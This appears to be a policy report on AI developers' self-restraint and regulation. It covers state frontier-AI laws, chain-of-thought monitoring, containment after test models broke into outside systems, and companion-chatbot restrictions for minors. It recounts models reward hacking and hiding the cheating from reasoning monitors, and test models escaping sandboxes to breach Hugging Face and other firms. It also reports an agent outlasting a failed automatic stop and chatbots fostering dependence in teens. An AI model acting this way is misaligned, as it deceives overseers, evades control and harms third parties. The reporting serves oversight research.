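California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish and review them at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The full duties apply to frontier model developers with more than $500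 million in annual revenue, a cutoff that New York's RAISE Act shares, as Lawfare notes.

The RAISE Act, not yet in force, has largely the same rules for frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Developers that do sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign the safety chapter must give regulators their framework and any updates, and they promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is closer to Anthropic's old promise than anything in the American laws, though each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

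These laws make it harder to weaken a framework secretly. In California, a developer could now be fined for unannounced changes like those Zhu counted, if the changes were material and the law covered the framework. But a developer can still weaken its framework openly, as long as it gives reasons. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

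SB 53 did not apply directly to Anthropic's promise to pause because the company complies with the law through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic submitted one document for the law and kept another for its real policy. The law encourages this because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to put modest promises in the legal document and ambitious ones elsewhere. The laws have therefore done more to ensure that frameworks exist than to make them strong.

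### The threshold, the statement and a six-week delay

When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, its policy called for measures the company had already planned: recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats, pursuing ambitious security research, and studying its models' behavior more systematically. The policy did not call for a pause. Under version 2, a comparable finding would have required much stronger safeguards before Anthropic continued, unless it invoked the escape clause.

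On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and its organizers cited the company's decision to drop the promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark heads, published leading figures' condemnation of this race, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

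Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. At the Nasdaq opening bell the next day, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as needed to be confident that they were safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). By the close the company was worth $1.75 trillion. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, had advised investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

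On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

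Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm the new one. But the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. The earlier filing also means the news was partly a repeat. Anthropic's share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news, but index funds were also due to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

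A leading developer can bear a delay of weeks much more easily than an open-ended pause. OpenAI also briefly paused some training in 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to go further and make every frontier developer wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor. In the worked example, such a law would stop B from continuing while A paused, so A would no longer have to trust B's promise.

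## Two training practices that AI developers have restricted

Anthropic's promise to pause was about whether to build a more capable model at all. Developers have also restricted two practices they use when building models: penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, and letting a model reach the live internet during training and testing. They turned against penalizing reasoning because of an experiment at OpenAI, and against internet access because of a series of break-ins, most of them disclosed in the summer of 2026.

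### How a penalty can teach a model to keep quiet

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers improve that reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic grader rewards the attempts that succeed. Sometimes a model learns to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program may find a way to pass the grader's tests while leaving the program broken. Models often write in their chain of thought that they are about to do this, so a second model that reads the reasoning can flag it.

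Penalizing a model whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut can teach it to hide the shortcut, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 60 percent of the time, earning an average reward of 0.6, while a shortcut always earns 1. If the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut, taking it openly earns 0.5, less than honest work, but taking it silently still earns 1. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever earns the most reward, so the model is likely to end up taking the shortcut without mentioning it, leaving the developer with the same problem and no warning. Penalizing the shortcut itself would work better, but a grader that could recognize the shortcut would not have rewarded it in the first place.

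Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the effect in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat on the tests, and used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to monitor it. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of the cheating they checked it on when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 percent when it could see only the model's actions.

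Baker and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that depended partly on the monitor's verdict on its reasoning. Under mild pressure the model cheated less and also solved more tasks. With more training it went back to cheating often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating, so the monitor missed most of it. The researchers advised developers to leave the reasoning alone even if a penalty would make the model perform or behave better in the short run, and called the lost improvement a "monitorability tax".

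OpenAI had made a similar argument before it had this evidence, when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had not trained the chain of thought to follow its policies because it wanted to be able to read the model's unaltered reasoning. The experiment gave other developers a reason to do the same.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose roughly 40 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Developers could lose it, they thought, by penalizing the reasoning, by rewarding good-looking final answers, which might change the reasoning indirectly, or by building new kinds of model that might reason without words. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can read the chain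 of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it, but did not ask them to promise never to train on the chain of thought.

### Google's accident

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning. Google did not use the run for any production model.

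Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

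Combining the last two figures gives an estimate of the damage. If 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The estimate is rough because the 26 percent refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed hacks.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed in this way. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. One small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a full-sized model, but it is useful evidence because Google accidentally reproduced a result that Baker and colleagues had produced deliberately at another company with another model.

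### What developers have promised about reasoning

Google has stated the clearest rule. In its safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it will "avoid training directly against our monitors" and will not use their output as a training signal, so that it can keep monitoring the chain of thought. Instead of penalizing the model for what the monitors catch, it uses those findings to harden its defenses. If a monitor catches a model exploiting a faulty test, for example, the developer can fix the test so that cheating no longer earns the reward, whether or not the model reveals it in its chain of thought. This takes more work than a penalty, because someone has to find and repair each fault.

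OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August 2026 that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions by lying in their chain of thought, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In November, OpenAI added that it evaluates, during training and before release, how well monitors can detect unsafe behavior, which is close to what Korbak and colleagues had requested.

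Anthropic's position is less clear. Its researchers had contributed to the position paper, but Cheng pointed out in November 2026 that the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap had no goal for alignment, the category where a rule like this would naturally appear. Anthropic could still follow the practice without listing it as a public goal.

"Avoid" and "minimize" both leave room for exceptions, and a developer can also break its rule by accident, as Google did. Indirect pressure is a further problem. According to thezvi, the training methods Google describes do not seem strong enough to have seriously damaged monitoring, but monitoring is getting harder anyway, perhaps partly because of indirect pressure. Cheng notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well a model can control what its reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released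 the model, because the test did not exist yet. A commenter replied that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an outlier in other ways too, and the scores do not show that training on its reasoning was the cause.

According to Fortune, Anthropic scientists and others have found that even an untouched chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motivations or goals.

### Models that got out during tests

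Reward hacking became much more serious in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and took the test solutions.

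OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its July 21 account. It found that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity internally, while Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. A week later, OpenAI reported that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services, and a few more during other tests. It deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it.

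On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own test records. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic, it identified three incidents the next day and notified the three affected organizations on July 27. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude had gained unauthorized access to all three. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, so about one run in 47,000 had led to a break-in. That rate is low, but a company that runs this many tests can expect even rare failures.

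After the review, Anthropic disclosed in September that an early version of Claude had broken into outside systems during a test in January. It discovered this only in August, despite having already checked, according to Reuters reporting in Ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*.

In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system over the internet, which it traced to a configuration mistake by an independent testing company, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic's three incidents in July's review also involved the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular. A developer that cuts its own computers off from the internet therefore removes only part of the risk unless its contractors do the same.

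None of the companies had intended these models to act on other people's systems. But some research used tools that could reach the internet, and the incidents led OpenAI to ask whether any frontier model should have live internet access during training.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Before the break-in became public, OpenAI was already having trouble with a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to the model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

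Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed the jobs to resume one at a time. It next paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tried out smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

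OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had previously covered only the work it considered riskiest. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Because these investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available, OpenAI has a practical reason to keep the chain of thought honest. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern, and expects them to stop the job if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

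The new measures included network controls meant to prevent any single failure from putting a model online. About a month later, on September 20, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access, and the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI credited its monitoring system with catching the contact, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

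Ynet recounts press reports of an OpenAI agent that got online from an environment meant to be completely isolated. The monitor detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept working for more than two hours.

Both training pauses were moratoria that ended when OpenAI judged that its protections were ready. The company could meet this condition through its own technical work, as could the biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. But OpenAI did not ask anyone outside the company to agree that the condition had been met, as the biologists did.

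### Frontier training without the internet

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. It announced the rule on October 23, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the decision to the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

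OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, explains the rule in more detail. OpenAI believes "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no live internet access". It runs the models in restricted environments on isolated virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release to customers.

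The rule applies only during training. Once a model has passed its review, staff can give it access to the internet and to OpenAI's internal systems, and customers use models online every day. OpenAI reasons that it knows least about a model's behavior during training, so it relies on containment then and on alignment and monitoring later. This makes sense if the reviews are good enough to catch a model that would misuse its access.

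A ban on live access would not by itself have prevented the July break-in, because that test already had no direct connection. The improvements in containment and monitoring matter more for such cases. The ban mostly removes connections that OpenAI used to allow on purpose. Shutting off the whole cluster also leaves fewer connections that someone could misconfigure, as happened in September.

OpenAI's statement is also a weaker promise than it appears. The company says its approach is based on the "current state" of research, so the restriction is closer to a moratorium than to a phase-out. The restriction has no measurable condition that outsiders could use to judge when it should end. The statement begins with "we believe", the kind of wording that the former CFIUS negotiator said government lawyers would strike.

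Two other measures make it easier to stop a job or to refuse to start one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those aviation and nuclear engineers write, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational. On November 9 it introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, all requests to run models under it are refused until it recovers.

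### What other developers changed

Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity tests was the quickest response, but it was narrower than OpenAI's later pauses because it covered tests, not training. The company also decided in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks, partly for security reasons.

Google has said that it is hardening its isolated test environments, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. It also monitors its models' actions and reasoning and has a dedicated team that responds to alerts. Meta blamed its testing contractor, which implies that the remedy would be better supervision of contractors. None of the three appears to have adopted a public rule like OpenAI's, which bars live internet access in all frontier training, though the White House accord that they and OpenAI signed in late September also addresses unintended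 access.

OpenAI has faced greater pressure. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups access to its models and training data so they can assess its safeguards.

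### What each restriction costs

A developer gives up less by not training on the chain of thought. It loses an easy training signal, which under mild pressure might even have improved the model, and has to repair faulty tests instead. It may also have to keep the raw reasoning from customers, as OpenAI did with o1, because unpolished reasoning can contain things the company would not want to publish. None of this requires delaying a launch. The developer also keeps a monitor that catches far more cheating, whatever its rivals do. The restraint therefore suffers less from the free-riding that undermined Anthropic's promise to pause.

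Keeping models offline is a much greater burden. OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run it. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in all, roughly a third of the time between OpenAI's July 21 disclosure and October 1, although they did not stop the same work. Developers whose products browse the web presumably must also train them on stored or simulated pages, which may prepare them less well for real ones.

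Much of the benefit of keeping models offline goes to others, such as Hugging Face and the organizations that Claude broke into. A developer would save money by skipping these precautions and leaving others exposed, unless lawsuits or laws made it pay for the damage. California's suit and the "AI Kill Switch" bill that members of Congress were preparing in August give developers reason to think they could be made to pay.

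The kind of evidence behind each restriction also affected how quickly developers acted and how well outsiders can judge the restriction. The break-ins had victims who could complain, and Anthropic stopped its tests within days. Baker and colleagues had only a result in a paper, and Google took over a year to publish a rule and admit a lapse. But a laboratory can repeat an experiment whenever someone doubts it, while people's memory of a break-in fades, and they could take a year without another one as a sign that the precautions are no longer needed.

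Some of OpenAI's spending on containment will still matter then. The isolated clusters are largely a one-off cost, like Unilever's new recipes. Monitoring and slower research are ongoing costs, and a developer would be tempted to cut them once the lawsuits end or a rival pulls ahead.

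## Companion chatbots for minors

In November 2025, Character.AI, a California company with about 70 employees in mid-2025, stopped letting anyone under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters, although no law required it to. The company turned away some of its own customers, whereas OpenAI and Google restricted how they build models.

A companion chatbot plays a consistent character and carries on something like a relationship with the user. Character.AI's characters imitate celebrities and fictional figures, and users can also create their own (Duffy, 2025, *Here's how Character.AI's new CEO plans to address fears*). The characters range from language tutors to romantic partners, and their replies mention facial expressions and gestures. One called "Therapist" claimed to be licensed, although it carried a disclaimer that it was not a real person. In August 2025 the company had 20 million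 monthly users, half of them born after 1997, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With 'AI Friends'*. By 2026 active users were spending an average of two hours a day on the app.

### The harms families alleged

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that he had fallen in love with the chatbot, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In December two Texas families also sued, alleging that chatbots had encouraged self-harm and exposed their children to sexual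 content. Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's suit in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

Surveys suggest that bad experiences are common, though most are much less serious than the worst cases. *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (Hinduja, 2026) reports a national study in which nearly half of the teenagers who used conversational chatbots had at least one harmful experience, ranging from misinformation to encouragement of self-harm. About 49 percent turned to the chatbots for emotional support, compared with 12 percent in a Pew survey that also covered AI used for homework and looking things up.

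Teenagers also lost something they valued when the company turned them away. In *How do teens use AI companions?* (Business Standard, 2026), researchers describe their analysis of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official online community. More than half of these users had made their own characters. Some used familiar characters for comfort, and one had written a three-book saga through the chats. People who post in a product's fan community probably like it more than most users do, so the posts are weak evidence of how common harm was.

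### From the first lawsuit to the ban

Character.AI first responded to the lawsuits with partial measures. On the day Garcia sued, it announced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Testers for Futurism's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* found that by January 2025 the company had blocked accounts with a stated age under 18 from chatting with many characters based on celebrities and popular fiction. A child could get around the block by giving a false age. The company also added a separate model for minors, a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, and an optional weekly email to parents.

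In August 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, was still predicting that people would have "AI friends". He reversed course within about ten weeks, during which the pressure from government grew quickly:

- In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other technology companies to explain how they protected minors, according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* (2025).
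- The same month, Garcia asked a Senate subcommittee to make companies verify ages and keep children under 18 away from chatbots.
- In October California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Since January 2026 it has required providers to block conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.
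- On October 28 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

Character.AI announced its ban on October 29. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would end "open-ended" chats for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators had asked how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This was a notable concession, because the company had spent a year improving those controls.

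SB 243 didn't require companies to turn minors away, so only a small part of the ban was early compliance.

### Why the company acted when it did

The lawsuits alone can't explain the timing of the ban, since Character.AI had faced them for a year and responded each time with narrower measures. The new pressure in September and October came from government, which fits the company's explanation citing regulators and news reports. Harrison Dupré notes in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the company did not mention the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to link a safety change to the harm it is accused of. The GUARD Act is an unlikely trigger because the company could hardly have prepared the ban in a day, though it may have known the bill was coming.

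But the lawsuits led to much of the government pressure. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, and the Los Angeles Times credits the suits with prompting California's bills.

Lawsuits also give a company a reason to stop serving minors that doesn't depend on a bill passing. Suppose minors bring in $3 million a year, and each year of serving them carries a 20 percent chance of a harm that ends in a $25 million settlement. Settlements then cost an average of $5 million a year, so the company does better without minors. This risk lasts as long as the company serves them, whereas the threat of a law fades if legislators lose interest. The company also can't free-ride on rivals that turn minors away, because their decision doesn't reduce its own liability.

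That pressure is weaker on a company that may not be able to pay. In its later bankruptcy filing, Character.AI said it hoped to resolve all the claims against it together through the process, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

### How Character.AI checks ages

A ban on minors is only as effective as the company's ability to identify them. Character.AI built a model that estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a user chooses, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It combined the model with outside services such as Persona and could fall back on facial recognition or government ID when those were not enough, according to TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

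Child safety advocates praised the ban but questioned the age checks. When age is estimated from behavior, most adults don't have to hand over a document, but the system will miss some teenagers and wrongly flag some adults. Stricter checks collect more sensitive data. A policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* that every form of age verification invades privacy.

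Minors could still use the app to make images, videos and stories, and to reread their old chats. For teenagers who had come for conversation, these features were a poor substitute. The company also used them to keep young users on the app, and it could have restored their access to chat at any time.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Its ban on chat for minors probably hurt too, but it is hard to say how much. About 10 percent of its 20 million users had given an age under 18, so some 2 million would have lost chat. By late 2026 the company had about 12 million monthly users, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en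 una subasta por quiebra* (2026). If both figures are right, the loss of declared minors explains at most a quarter of the fall. Teenagers who had lied about their age may account for more of it. However, the Los Angeles Times was still reporting over 20 million users in October. The company had struggled to earn money long before the ban.

Character.AI was still citing its limits on under-18 chat as a safety measure that month, according to *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026). But in a court filing, a coalition of 40 state attorneys general called the restrictions incomplete and "not compulsory" and warned that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

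In early December Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, won the auction for Character.ai's app and business. It bid about $32 million in total, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge was due to consider the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. More than 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts had a declared age under 18.

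The exclusion protects those children's conversations, but it doesn't oblige the buyer to continue the ban. The buyer may also receive the account and chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20. Character.AI could reduce that risk by also excluding accounts it has inferred belong to minors, since it records inferred ages as well as declared ones.

The ban has lasted about a year, through a bankruptcy, but it has not yet had to last without the pressure behind it, which has never eased. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026 and Pennsylvania in May, and the company reached preliminary settlements with five families.

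A buyer that wanted to let minors back in would also soon face new laws. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Chatbot safety laws in New York, California, Colorado and Connecticut are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026).

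Congress has moved more slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by August. The bill would not let companies rely on a user's stated age. Hinduja supports parts of it but argues that it defines companions too broadly and fails to separate them from general-purpose assistants. In August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental controls instead of a ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026).

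### Meta and OpenAI kept their teenage users

Anand hoped the ban would raise "the bar for everybody else", but Meta and OpenAI instead changed how their chatbots treat teenagers. Meta revised its policy after a Reuters report in 2025, according to The Verge. Outsiders can check such a change only by posing as teenagers and recording the answers.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and its head of youth and families said the model should not role-play with a teenager or claim to be a friend. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested it with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. The blocks on role-play and romance worked, and answers to teenagers in crisis improved, but alerts to parents rarely arrived. When a tester said that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", according to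 KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

The age check also failed. Over a week, testers using accounts registered to adults sent 982 prompts containing signs that they were teenagers, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages but never switched the accounts to the teen version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*.

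OpenAI objected to the methods, especially for the parental alerts, because the link between a teenager's account and a parent's takes several hours to become active. This may explain some of the missing alerts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, a report from inside the testing team, says that one of the failed tests used a new account. Common Sense Media has also campaigned for a law to keep minors off companion apps, so it is not a neutral tester. But the objection about linking doesn't apply to the age test, and OpenAI had promised that its system would consider what users talk about. On the evidence so far, OpenAI has kept its promise on role-play but not on identifying teenagers.

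### China's July deadline

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on humanlike AI services that took effect on July 15. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and need a parent's consent before offering humanlike services to children under 14, according to The Indian Express. They must check whether users are minors, warn users about excessive use and intervene when someone seems addicted. They also may not train models on sensitive conversations with any user, adult or minor.

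Tencent removed custom personas from its Yuanbao chatbot in June. Alibaba withdrew humanlike agents from Qwen on July 10 and other agent features on July 15. Also on July 15, ByteDance closed the persona feature in Doubao, which is China's most popular chatbot and has over 300 million monthly users. NetEase planned to shut down an entire companion app on July 14.

ByteDance attributed its decision to "product adjustment". An industry observer quoted by Global Times thought the companies wanted to comply with the rules and spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. The commercial motive may well be real, but it can't explain why four competitors quit within about six weeks, just before a legal deadline. The threat of enforcement was also credible, since the regulator had removed more than 3,500 AI products in a crackdown that began in April.

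Most of this was early compliance, because the companies chose little beyond whether to stop at the deadline or a few weeks earlier. If the regulator had withdrawn the rules in May, the companies would probably have kept the features. Character.AI, however, would still have faced lawsuits and investigations if any one bill had failed.

The Chinese companies went further than the rules in one respect, voluntarily withdrawing the personas from adults too. Their motive was probably not concern for adults, since dropping the feature spared each company from building age checks and addiction controls around it in a general-purpose app. ByteDance also stayed in the business. Its notice directed Doubao users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

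## From the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 accord

The companion chatbot companies decided separately how to treat teenagers, but leading AI developers have twice made joint commitments at the White House's request, first to the Biden administration in July 2023 and then to President Trump in September 2026. Neither agreement is a phase-out, because the developers promised to take precautions, not to give up any practice. Still, the agreements are the American government's main attempts to get restraint from the industry without a law.

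### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The table lists the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), with the average score that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later gave the 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

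| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous abilities and flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks | 92% |
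| Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and how to use them | 64% |
| Give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Use advanced AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |

The commitments covered less than the list suggests, because those that mentioned models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose new model only matched GPT-4 had not committed to red-teaming it. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, which made more sense for companies behind the leaders.

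The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Biden's officials called them a first step toward binding obligations. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place. No federal regulation has replaced them. State laws now cover some of the same issues, such as safety reports, but it is unclear from the 2023 text whether a state law would release the companies from their commitments.

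### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. One was whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They relied only on what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

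The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while every other company had signed at least 15 months before it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' ranking, with an average score of 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. In the chemical industry, members of Responsible Care had done no better than nonmembers. But King and Lenox could measure what chemical plants released, whereas Wang and colleagues could measure only what companies chose to publish, which gives an advantage to large developers with staff to write safety reports.

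Protecting model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues report it as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because they list Palantir among the companies that scored zero but give it full marks in the detailed results. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators.

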